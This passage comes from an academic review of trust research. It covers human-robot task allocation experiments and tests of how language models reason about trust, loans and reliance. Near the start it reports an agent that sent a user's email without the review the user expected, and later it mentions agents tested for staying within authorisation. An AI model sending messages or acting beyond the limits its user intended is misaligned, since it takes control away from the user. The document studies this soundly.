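Pochampally and colleagues interpret the results with the ABI model, counting the quality of the agent's work as ability and its respect for the limits of its authorisation as integrity. This makes permission a matter of the agent's character, whereas the three-part division treats it as an external factor. Both descriptions are needed, because the student decides whether to authorise an email, and can change that decision in a second, but whether the agent waits for authorisation depends on the agent. A user who has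 seen it wait before has some reason to expect it to wait again.

One student's complaint fits neither description easily. The student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped to let a person review the text. The instruction's wording permitted the agent to send the email, and it is hard to accuse an agent of lacking integrity for doing as it was told. The student seems to have meant to authorise only an email they would approve of, but did not say so. An agent would need to recognise that unstated limit as well as respect it, so the failure is partly one of understanding.

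The students did not rate integrity separately, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the unreviewed email lowered their opinion of the agent's character or only made them want different settings. Their requests suggest the latter, since 15 of the 20 wanted better previews before the agent acted and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. Such prompts would be a form of regimentation if the agent couldn't bypass them.

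## Experiments in which a machine judges or allows for people

Machines that work with people also have to decide whom to rely on. Centeio Jorge imagines a small rescue robot that finds a survivor under rubble and has to call a human colleague for help. It should call someone who is strong enough to carry the survivor and willing to go to that spot.

Trust in which the trustor is an artificial agent is called *artificial trust*, a term Azevedo-Sa and colleagues introduced to distinguish it from the "natural" trust of a human trustor. Centeio Jorge treats trust as a belief, which a program can calculate with and update. Artificial trust is inspired by human trust but isn't meant to reproduce it. Some researchers still dislike the word "trust" and think developers should talk about expectation or reliability.

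A machine that judges a person may also have to estimate what the person thinks of the machine. Centeio Jorge's example is a car that can drive itself but normally leaves the driving to a human and gives instructions. Before it leaves the driver in control, the car needs to estimate whether the driver would obey a warning not to change lanes, and a driver who thinks the car is stupid may ignore the warning. If $a$ is the car and $h$ the driver, the car needs the nested belief

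$$B_a\big(B_h(TW_a)\big),$$

which is its estimate of how trustworthy the driver thinks it is. The machine's own behaviour can therefore change the quality it is trying to measure. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, cite a study in which a machine's malfunction made its human partner less willing to cooperate.

### Fetching groceries for two agents

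Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, studied what a program could learn about people by watching them work. They recruited 54 people, mostly through their own networks, to play a ten-minute online game set in a supermarket. Two simple scripted agents, X and Z, each asked for a product. The player chose one agent to help, searched the aisles, brought the product back and pressed "Collected".

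A player could also press "Give up", or press "Collected" without having the right product, which counted as a lie. A real delivery earned 10 points for the player and 10 for the team. A lie also earned the player 10 points, but the team lost 5, so players who cared only about their own score had a reason to lie. If a player gave up, the player and the team both lost 5 points.

The researchers divided the players into four groups, in order to vary the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' ABI model:

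- One group played the ordinary game, in which players could see only nearby products.
- To vary ability, another group could see every product from anywhere in the shop.
- To vary benevolence, a third group imagined that Agent X was a friend and Agent Z a newcomer. Agent X also had the same colour as the player and wrote in a friendlier way.
- To vary integrity, the last group imagined a temporary job that paid according to their personal score.

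The program could not observe these qualities directly, so the researchers chose signs for it to count:

| Quality | Sign |
|---|---|
| Ability | Time per product, steps per product (adjusted for distance) and speed of movement |
| Benevolence | Favouritism: the share of all the player's deliveries that went to Agent X |
| Integrity | Honesty: how rarely the player lied |
| Integrity | Commitment: how rarely the player gave up |
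| Integrity | Fairness: how evenly any lies, or any give-ups, fell on the two agents |

After the game, players rated their own ability, integrity and benevolence towards Agent X on a questionnaire adapted from one about trust in military teams.

Players who had heard the story about friendship rated their benevolence towards X at 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 in the ordinary group, but both groups made about 60% of their deliveries to X. Players who could see the whole shop took about 28% less time per product, although individual times varied so much that Centeio Jorge puts the probability of a real advantage at only 82%. Few players lied in response to the promise of pay.

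### What the signs could and could not show

Centeio Jorge compared the self-ratings with the signs. The overall self-rating in this table combines all three qualities:

| Self-rating | What the program observed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trustworthiness | Share of X's requests fulfilled | 0.5 |
| Overall trustworthiness | Number of products delivered to X | 0.3 |
| Benevolence | Favouritism | 0.3 |
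| Ability | Time per product | −0.2 |
| Integrity | Honesty | 0.1 |
| Integrity | Commitment | 0.0 |

The highest correlation, 0.5, is moderate. A third of the questions asked how well the player had looked after Agent X, and players answered them just after ten minutes of either helping X or not. The correlation therefore shows that people can describe their recent behaviour fairly well, but it doesn't show that a program could have predicted that behaviour.

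Almost nobody gave up, so the program had no variation in commitment to detect, and the zero for commitment does not show that it is unimportant. Players may have felt watched, since an experimenter was on a call with them throughout, and the task was easy enough for anyone to finish. The researchers had designed it so that a player could fail only by lying or giving up, so "ability" came down to speed.

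Favouritism had a much higher correlation, 0.8, with the share of X's requests that the player fulfilled. This looks like strong evidence that favouritism is a good sign of trustworthiness, but Centeio Jorge notes that the definitions of the two measures make a high correlation unsurprising. Write $s_X$ and $s_Z$ for the number of deliveries to each agent. Both measures have $s_X$ as the numerator, and under the rules of the game their denominators are also nearly the same. Agent X made a new request whenever the player finished with its last one or chose to help Z instead. If the player never lied or gave up, the number of requests from X was therefore about $s_X + s_Z + 1$, where the 1 is the request still on the screen at the end. This gives

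$$\text{favouritism} = \frac{s_X}{s_X+s_Z}, \qquad \text{share fulfilled} \approx \frac{s_X}{s_X+s_Z+1}.$$

For a player who made six deliveries to X and four to Z, the two values are 0.60 and 0.55. They differ substantially only for players who delivered very little, lied or gave up.

The share of requests fulfilled is therefore a poor measure of trustworthiness. It mostly reflects which agent the player chose to help, so someone who worked hard and divided their time evenly would score about half. Of the 50 players who answered a question about their goals, 15 said they had tried to help both agents equally.

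### From good character to costs and benefits

Centeio Jorge changed the model because of the players' answers about their goals. Players could tick several goals, and the most popular were collecting as many products as possible (39 players) and collecting them as fast as possible (34). About half said they went for the easiest products, because they recognised the icon (26) or because the product was close (25). Only two said they had aimed to help Agent X in particular. Many players hardly looked at the chat, and some said they did not see the agents as teammates.

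Centeio Jorge concluded that these players had chosen tasks by weighing effort against reward, and that benevolence and integrity were not enough to predict what they would do. The model could keep ability as competence, but to judge willingness, a program would need to know how demanding and how rewarding each task seemed to the person. The later studies therefore use competence and willingness, the pair in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, and no longer treat benevolence and integrity as separate beliefs. Centeio Jorge still expects a person's character to influence how they weigh a task's demands against its benefits, as when a kind nurse counts a patient's relief as a reward.

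*Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) had already included perceived cost and benefit in its model after a preliminary study, before the full results. This choice was based partly on the "law of least effort", according to which people choose the easier of two equally rewarding tasks.

The evidence for the change is suggestive but indirect. The researchers wrote the list of goals with effort and reward in mind, and players only had to tick the ones that applied. The program recorded how far away each product was, but the researchers do not report whether players really chose the nearer one. The game was also a poor test of benevolence, because players spent only ten minutes with two scripted strangers, and Mayer and colleagues expect benevolence to matter more as a relationship develops. A nurse who has worked with the same manager for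 years might well agree to an inconvenient shift out of goodwill.

If the cost-benefit account is right, willingness also depends on ability and external circumstances. Centeio Jorge and colleagues point out that a player with a photographic memory could effortlessly fetch a product they had seen before. Greater ability reduces the effort a task takes and so makes the person more willing to do it. Circumstances have a similar effect, since a nearby product takes less effort to fetch than a distant one.

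### A robot that takes the tasks people dislike

The second study tested a simpler method, asking people how willing they are. By then, Centeio Jorge had added willingness to the planning table for human-machine teams, but nobody knew whether people would work better with a robot, or trust it more, if it took their willingness into account.

Centeio Jorge reports results from 72 people, mostly from technical backgrounds, who each played two simulated search-and-rescue missions. The player and a virtual robot had five minutes to bring victims to a safe zone in a set order. The victims were on dry ground or in water, and either nearby or further away. In water, the player's figure moved jerkily and a warning beeped. The researchers also told players to imagine they disliked going into the water, and gave them the personal goal of spending as little time there as possible.

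After a practice round, players rated on a scale from 1 to 6 how willing they were to rescue victims in each kind of place. The averages were 5.78 for dry ground, 5.69 for nearby areas, 4.99 for distant areas and 3.75 for water.

Each player then worked with two robots, one per mission. The robots behaved identically during the mission but proposed different plans for who should search where. The baseline robot gave every player the same areas, half of them dry and half in water. The other robot added up the player's ratings for each kind of area and gave the player the two kinds with the highest totals. With the average ratings, the totals are:

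| Kind of area | Calculation | Total | Who searches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and near | 5.78 + 5.69 | 11.47 | Player |
| Dry and far | 5.78 + 4.99 | 10.77 | Player |
| Water and near | 3.75 + 5.69 | 9.44 | Robot |
| Water and far | 3.75 + 4.99 | 8.74 | Robot |

A player with these ratings would stay out of the water for the whole mission, and the robot would do all the work there. Some players could change the plan before the mission began, as long as they and the robot kept the same number of areas. The other players had to accept the plan.

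Players who could change the plan made an average of 0.37 changes to the willingness-based plan and 1.20 to the baseline plan. This is good evidence that the ratings captured something players cared about, at least within the game.

Among the 64 players who had not given every area the same rating, 56% said they would be more likely to work with the willingness-based robot again, and 25% chose the baseline robot. Most of the rest would work with either. Forty of the 64 correctly said that only the willingness-based robot had taken their willingness into account. Of those 40, 27 preferred that robot and nine preferred the baseline robot.

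The preference did not extend to trust. Players rated each robot on seven-point scales after the mission, including one for "team fluency", or how smoothly the two had worked together:

| Rating | Could change plan: willingness-based | Could change plan: baseline | Fixed plan: willingness-based | Fixed plan: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.04 | 4.82 | 5.03 | 5.06 |
| Robot's benevolence | 4.53 | 4.24 | 4.30 | 4.09 |
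| Team fluency | 5.18 | 4.90 | 4.74 | 4.83 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The willingness-based robot scored slightly higher for benevolence in both groups, as one might expect of a robot that does the unpleasant work. But a study of this size could easily miss a small effect or produce such a difference by chance. Every team completed every mission in time. Centeio Jorge suggests that trust stayed high because both robots were effective, and that people in an urgent rescue care mostly about effectiveness.

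Being able to change the plan had a clearer effect. Players with this option finished their missions about 19 seconds sooner. Centeio Jorge takes this as support for giving people more control over how work is divided. But players who could edit the plan may also have studied it more closely before the clock started. If that explains the difference, making everyone read the plan carefully might save as much time.

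### How much should willingness count?

When the players ranked four goals for a robot that allocates tasks, most put effectiveness first, efficiency second and their own willingness third. Nearly all put the robot's "willingness" last. The players rated their own willingness as more important in a year of frequent missions (4.1 on average) than in a single mission (3.4).

Players could also say what would change their ranking. Twenty-one said that their willingness should count for more when less was at stake, and eight said it should count for more when the task was less urgent. A hospital might apply this by letting nurses choose among routine jobs but sending the nearest nurse to a cardiac arrest. Centeio Jorge draws a similar conclusion, but the experiment included only one short, urgent kind of task, so the claim about longer collaborations rests on what people imagined they would want.

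A more basic problem is that the researchers created the differences in willingness themselves, by telling players to dislike water. The players then rated water low, but Centeio Jorge acknowledges that they did not form this preference freely. Some may have followed the instructions without feeling any discomfort, and they would have had little reason to be grateful to a robot that kept them dry. People who really hate washing up might react more strongly to a robot that takes it over.

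The researchers also designed the tasks so that player and robot were about equally able to do each of them. This isolates the effect of willingness, but it means the experiment can't show how to trade ability against willingness, because no player had to accept a less able performer in exchange for a more willing one. A manager faces that hard choice when a skilled nurse is reluctant and a half-trained one is eager. The answer may depend on the purpose of the task. Centeio Jorge notes that if the aim is to help someone improve, the best task may be one they do badly but want to learn.

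The ratings also measured something closer to preference than to willingness in the sense of an intention to act. Players generally stuck to the areas they had been given, whichever plan they had, and all the missions succeeded. Players who disliked the water therefore went in when the plan required it, which makes them willing in the three-part division. A nurse who hates night shifts but always turns up for them would score low on this scale, and a manager who used the score to predict whether the nurse would come to work would be wrong.

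Preferences may still be worth measuring for other reasons. Centeio Jorge warns that constantly giving people work they dislike can wear them down, so a dislike that has no immediate effect might eventually lead someone to resign. But a program that assigns work to keep people comfortable needs different information from one that predicts whether the work will get done.

### Measuring willingness without a ground truth

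Researchers have no *ground truth*, an independent record of the right answer, for willingness. Centeio Jorge describes this lack as the central challenge for models of artificial trust. By contrast, researchers who train a program to recognise tumours can compare its answers with a biopsy. Self-ratings are a weak substitute because people may misjudge themselves. Researchers may also only confirm their own assumptions if they decide what trustworthiness is, choose signs of it and then design a task around those signs.

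Asking people directly avoids some guesswork, but they may answer differently once their answers have consequences. Workers who learn that the robot takes over disliked tasks might exaggerate their dislike, and workers who fear losing their jobs might claim to like everything. Asking also takes time, and Centeio Jorge doubts that users will always want to supply the information that would give them more control.

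Centeio Jorge and colleagues propose judging a model by whether it improves the team's performance and the person's satisfaction and trust. The dissertation adds that researchers could compare the model with a deliberately crude one, such as one that trusts everyone equally. This is a sensible test of whether a model is useful but a weaker test of whether it is accurate, since a robot might please people by taking every unpleasant job without any information about them as individuals.

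Part of the problem seems easier than Centeio Jorge suggests. If a program predicts that a nurse will give an injection, anyone can check whether the nurse gave it. It is harder to find out why a prediction failed, but the three conditions can help. If the nurse has given many such injections, the drug is in the cabinet and the doctor has signed, unwillingness is the most likely explanation for a missed injection. An experimenter could test willingness in the same way, by making a task easy and free of obstacles and seeing who does it. The supermarket game nearly did this, but two agents were asking for help at once, so a player who ignored X might have been busy with Z.

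The game also shows how easily circumstances can be mistaken for a lack of ability. The server responded slowly, especially to players who lived far from it. A program that judged ability by time per product would have rated those players lower because of the delay.

### When a machine's judgement shuts people out

A mistake like this matters more when the score is used to decide who gets work. Centeio Jorge observes that people are very sensitive to how others judge their trustworthiness, and have good reason to fear that a bad rating will lose them a job or a loan. A machine can imply such a rating without using the word "trust". *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) gives the example of a bank that asks an AI system how much to lend an applicant, where the sum it recommends implies some level of trust in that person.

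Centeio Jorge is particularly concerned that programs which infer willingness from behaviour could misread people with disabilities, people who communicate in unusual ways or people from other cultures. Someone who avoids eye contact and answers slowly may be just as keen to do the work as anyone else. A score that is reasonable for one task may also be applied to other tasks, so that someone who was slow at fetching groceries is labelled "untrustworthy" in general.

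Judging a person untrustworthy can also make them less trustworthy. If a robot stops giving someone difficult tasks, that person loses the chance to improve. Someone who notices that the robot has rated them poorly may come to distrust it, and may start to work around it or even sabotage it.

Centeio Jorge replies that developers can reduce these dangers without giving up artificial trust by using criteria that fit the task, monitoring the results for bias and keeping people in charge of decisions. Workers should be able to see and change the program's recommendations and object to unfair treatment. The program should sometimes give tasks to people it rates less highly, and it should not repeatedly exclude anyone from a kind of task without their consent. Centeio Jorge adds that the research aims to support people's well-being and dignity, not to maximise efficiency regardless of the consequences.

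These safeguards answer the objection better for a small team than for a bank. A firefighter can look at a robot's plan and change it before the mission, as players did in the second study. A loan applicant usually can't edit the lender's decision, and the lender has little reason to risk money on people with low scores just to find out whether the scores are right. People who use the method later also don't have to share the researchers' good intentions. Centeio Jorge makes this point about military uses, which the dissertation does not aim to support but which attract some of the largest budgets for this kind of research.

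Keeping the three conditions separate also gives people some protection against unfair judgments. Suppose a warehouse program logs that a worker in a wheelchair never fetches anything from the top shelf. A program that kept a single score would count this against the worker. One with a separate entry for external factors could record that the shelf is too high, which the employer could fix, but only if someone had first entered information about the shelf.

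## Tests of language models that reason about trust

A language model might work out from an ordinary account of the warehouse job that the worker couldn't reach the top shelf. Researchers have begun to test how such models reason about trust, but their questions are mostly about people's skill and character, and rarely about obstacles like the out-of-reach shelf.

### A professor and a student

In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Gemma 2 a definition of trust drawn from Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. Newer models have since superseded all four. Under this definition, trust in another person depends on their willingness to do what is needed, their competence to do it well, and safety, meaning that they pose no harm.

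The models then read five invented conversations between Daniel Hayes, a professor, and Alex Johns, who hopes to do a PhD with him. After each one, they answered three questions: what each person's goal was, how much trust there was given both people's willingness, competence and security, and how the trustee could earn more trust. A summary of each answer went into the next prompt so the model could follow the relationship as it developed.

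By the fourth conversation, Alex has missed a second deadline because he spent too long on one technical problem and never asked for help. The professor simplifies the task and asks for weekly updates. GPT-4o described trust as strained but recoverable. It wrote that the professor now doubted Alex's ability to solve problems alone, that Alex was willing to make amends, and that he could still safely admit difficulties.

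This reading is sensible, but GPT-4o also wrote under "willingness" that the professor had become less willing to trust Alex. That confuses the professor's willingness to rely on Alex with Alex's willingness to do the task.

The prompt had no heading for external conditions, so the study doesn't test them. In the first conversation, though, the professor asks whether Alex has looked into the rules on using AI in healthcare, which is a question about external permission. GPT-4o put it under safety. The missed deadline may also have had an external cause, such as too little time for such a hard task, but none of the questions put to the models covered this.

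Debnath and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented a detail after the first conversation. It said the professor wanted "a clear methodological approach" in the proposal, though he had asked for a clear, practical plan and never mentioned a methodological approach. The error was small, but it could mislead someone who hadn't read the conversation.

Debnath and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 3 by how closely they matched the first author's reading. For the overall level of trust after the missed deadline, three models got full marks and Mixtral got 1. On willingness, Mixtral got full marks while Llama and Gemma got 1. These scores measure agreement with one person about a handful of texts. The prompt and the second question named willingness and competence, so the study can't show whether a model would separate them without being told to.

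In the second part, each model played one side of a new relationship. As Sofia Martínez, a new assistant professor looking for PhD students, GPT-4o planned to win an applicant's trust by replying warmly to show willingness, sharing Martínez's publications to show competence, and explaining admission and funding to make the applicant feel safe. It would then arrange a video call and introduce the applicant to current students. As the applicant, it would stress shared research interests and send documents promptly.

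Debnath and colleagues conclude that the professor's plan would succeed, but no applicant read it. In the background story, Martínez is very busy with teaching, but GPT-4o left this out of the plan. An applicant would want to know this because it limits how much supervision Martínez can give.

### Loans, babysitters and 43,200 answers

In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover describe a much larger experiment. They tested whether a model's decisions depend on a person's competence, benevolence and integrity, the three factors of the ABI model, and wrote five scenarios for the test. In one, an employee rates a senior manager. In the others, the model decides how much to lend a friend who is starting a business, how much to donate to a friend's charity, how many days to travel with a trip instructor, and how many hours to leave a child with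 a babysitter.

The descriptions presented a person as high or low in each of the three qualities and varied the person's gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), which gave 144 combinations. Lerman and Dover ran each combination 12 times for five models in five scenarios, a total of 43,200 runs. After each decision, the model rated the person's three qualities on a five-point scale. About 1,000 people answered the same questions, 200 for each scenario.

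The models' ratings reflected the differences in the descriptions. In the senior manager scenario, their ratings of competence were 3.58 points higher on average when the description presented it as high, compared with 1.57 points for the human participants. The gaps for benevolence and integrity were 3.29 and 3.22 points for the models, and 1.49 and 1.28 for the participants.

The next table shows how the loan size changed with each quality when the others stayed the same. Amounts are in dollars, rounded to the nearest hundred, and those in parentheses were not statistically significant.

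| Change | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point more competence | 16,500 | 5,900 | 17,600 | 7,200 | 10,800 | 4,100 |
| One point more benevolence | −1,900 | −500 | −5,600 | (500) | (−1,300) | −7,500 |
| One point more integrity | 9,900 | 4,800 | 10,300 | 11,500 | 14,000 | 8,900 |
| Male, not female | 5,400 | 2,700 | 7,300 | 1,900 | 7,700 | (−4,300) |
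| Aged 60, not 20 | 23,200 | 16,600 | 34,700 | 10,800 | 14,500 | (−4,200) |
| Jewish, not Christian | (3,000) | 1,700 | 13,900 | 2,600 | 13,100 | (4,500) |
| Muslim, not Christian | −6,200 | −5,000 | (−600) | (−300) | (900) | (3,700) |

All five models lent more to competent and honest applicants, but the size of the increase differed between models. They also lent more to men and to older applicants with the same description. For every model, being 60 instead of 20 increased the loan more than an extra point of competence did.

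These biases were strongest when money was involved. In the donation scenario, o3-mini gave about $1,700 more to a 60-year-old than to a 20-year-old, while GPT-5 gave about $100 more. The senior manager and babysitter scenarios showed little bias. In the trip instructor scenario, Gemini 2 Flash showed the opposite bias and recommended 18 fewer days with a 60-year-old.

Lerman and Dover conclude that the models were more biased than people. The evidence that the models were biased is strong, but the evidence that people were less biased is weaker. With only about 200 people per scenario, even a difference of $4,000 between men and women could be due to chance, so the survey might have missed human biases as large as some of the models'.

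The negative figures for benevolence also need to be read with caution, because people's ratings of benevolence and honesty were so strongly correlated (0.87) that their effects are hard to separate. Lerman and Dover call this a halo effect, in which someone who seems good in one way seems good in others. The models' ratings of the three qualities were generally less correlated.

The three ratings and the demographic details together also explained much more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's:

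| Decision | Variation explained, models | Variation explained, people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a senior manager | 68–82% | 62% |
| Loan | 23–64% | 4% |
| Donation | 6–26% | under 1% |
| Days with a trip instructor | 26–53% | 24% |
| Hours with a babysitter | 56–84% | 21% |

Lerman and Dover see the models as more rigid than people. Part of the gap may come from the design. The scenario left out how much the friend needed, so the 200 people had to rely on their own ideas of a normal loan, and repeated runs of one model are likely to differ less than those ideas do. The models also gave their ratings in the same conversation as their decision, which Lerman and Dover acknowledge could make the two agree more closely.

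Like the equations from the drone experiment, the analysis only adds the effects of the qualities together, so it can't show whether a model treats any of them as necessary. Lerman and Dover's data could be used to test this, since the descriptions include every combination of high and low levels of the qualities. The data can't be used to test whether a model treats external conditions as necessary, because the descriptions never varied them. For example, no applicant faced a shortage of customers or lacked a licence to trade.

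Which quality matters most seems to depend on the task. Competence usually counted for more than benevolence in Lerman and Dover's scenarios, but *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's answers in a game about sharing money depended far more on the other player's warmth than on their competence. This is reasonable, because returning money takes little skill.

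### Different measures, different answers

Both studies rely on what a model writes when someone asks it about trust. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, a paper from a 2026 conference, checked whether such answers agree with other signs of trust. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each talk to a copy of itself, and measured one copy's trust in the other in three ways:

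- A questionnaire that psychologists use for close relationships asked how dependable and predictable the partner was, and how much faith the model had in it.
- Investment games asked how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 the model would hand over in the hope of getting some back.
- A persuasion test checked whether the model changed its answer to a contentious question after the partner argued against it. The argument was the same however much trust the pair had built.

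Buyl and colleagues tried 24 ways of building trust, including small talk, scripted conversations and instructions describing a long friendship. Small talk raised the models' reported trust in their partner by 7 to 15 percentage points and made them change their answers to contentious questions 16 to 18 points more often. But its effect on high-stakes investments ranged from a 10-point fall to a 6-point rise.

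Across the 24 methods, the effects on the two persuasion tests had a correlation of 0.88. Correlations between different kinds of measure ranged from −0.54 to 0.13. The lowest was between reported faith and medium-stakes investment, so methods that increased the models' reported faith more tended to increase their investment less. Most of the other correlations were close to zero, and 24 methods is a small sample, so the different kinds of measure are better described as unrelated than as opposed.

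The measures can disagree without any of them being wrong, because relying on someone to return money is a different task from relying on their opinion of a politician, and Falcone and Castelfranchi would expect trust to differ between the two. But the disagreement does make a model's description of trust, as in the professor and student study, poor evidence of what the model would do if it had to rely on somebody. Lerman and Dover's loans and babysitting hours are closer to decisions, but the model loses nothing if the friend defaults. Their results also differ by measure, since the qualities explained most of people's answers to a questionnaire about the manager but almost none of their donations.

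A model's agreement with people can also be misleading. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models judged whistleblowers' moral character similarly to people, but saw their motives as more helpful and less hostile than people did. A model could therefore trust the same people a human manager would, but disagree about why they are willing to do a task.

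Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, examined a model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. They gave GPT-J-6B, a small open model, one-line stories in which a colleague did or did not show some quality. They used the difference in the model's average activity between the two sets as a direction for that quality, then measured its similarity to the direction for trust, where 1 means the directions are the same. Willingness scored 0.89 and competence 0.85. Among five theories of trust, the concepts in Castelfranchi and Falcone's had the highest average similarity, at 0.73.

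The next theory was close behind at 0.70, and the list of concepts included neither opportunity nor permission. Mayer and colleagues' model came last at 0.45, largely because its concepts on the list included "risk". Without risk, its average would be about 0.62. The score of −0.14 for benevolence is more puzzling, since the stories contrasted a kind colleague with a spiteful one. The directions may partly reflect how the stories were worded.

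### Paying to check, and paying for protection

In newer tests, misplaced trust has consequences. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) puts models in a game where four agents must combine their answers into a password to escape. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle, and an agent that offers a wrong password dies. The paper measures trust by how much less a model checks than it does when it has no memory of earlier games. With a teammate who was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its checks from 4.9 a game to 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash only went from 6.2 to 5.7.

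Chen's measure addresses the problem that it is easy to say something without acting on it, but the game varies only the teammate's record of right and wrong answers. A wrong answer could come from a teammate who can't solve the puzzle or one who won't, and the others in the game can't tell which.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about relying on a partner, and calculated the best choice for each decision. In one scenario, the partner succeeds at a kind of job 90% of the time if it is good at that job and 30% of the time if it is weak. The chance that the partner is good starts at 0.70. One success raises it to 0.875, but a software change then lowers it to 0.725, so the next such job has a 73.5% chance of success. If failure costs 12, relying on the partner costs $12 \times 0.265 = 3.18$ on average, which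 is slightly better than paying 3.5 for a guaranteed backup.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 57% to 82%, and their mistakes often came from too much caution. In a scenario about contracts, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 responded to a partner's success or failure but bought more protection than they needed in both cases.

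Castelfranchi and Falcone wanted separate beliefs to guide the choice of remedy, and some of the choices in the scenarios resemble those remedies. A performance contract can increase a partner's effort, and in other scenarios support can make a partner more reliable. But the instructions give the rules and probabilities for each choice, so the model doesn't have to work out whether a failure came from a lack of skill, effort or opportunity. Even the seventeen scenarios about authorisation and responsibility don't vary permission separately from the other conditions.

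*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) does isolate permission, by testing whether AI agents stay within what a user's instructions allow. The agents are the trustees in these tests, so the paper doesn't examine how they judge whether somebody else has permission.

A search found no test that varies ability, willingness and external conditions separately. Such a test could use eight versions of a case in which a nurse is due to give a patient an injection. The versions would cover every combination of whether the nurse has the skill, intends to give the injection and has the drug. The model would predict whether the patient gets the injection and recommend what the nurse's manager should do. Two more versions could remove only the doctor's signature, and the nurse would follow the rule requiring it in one version and ignore the rule in the other.
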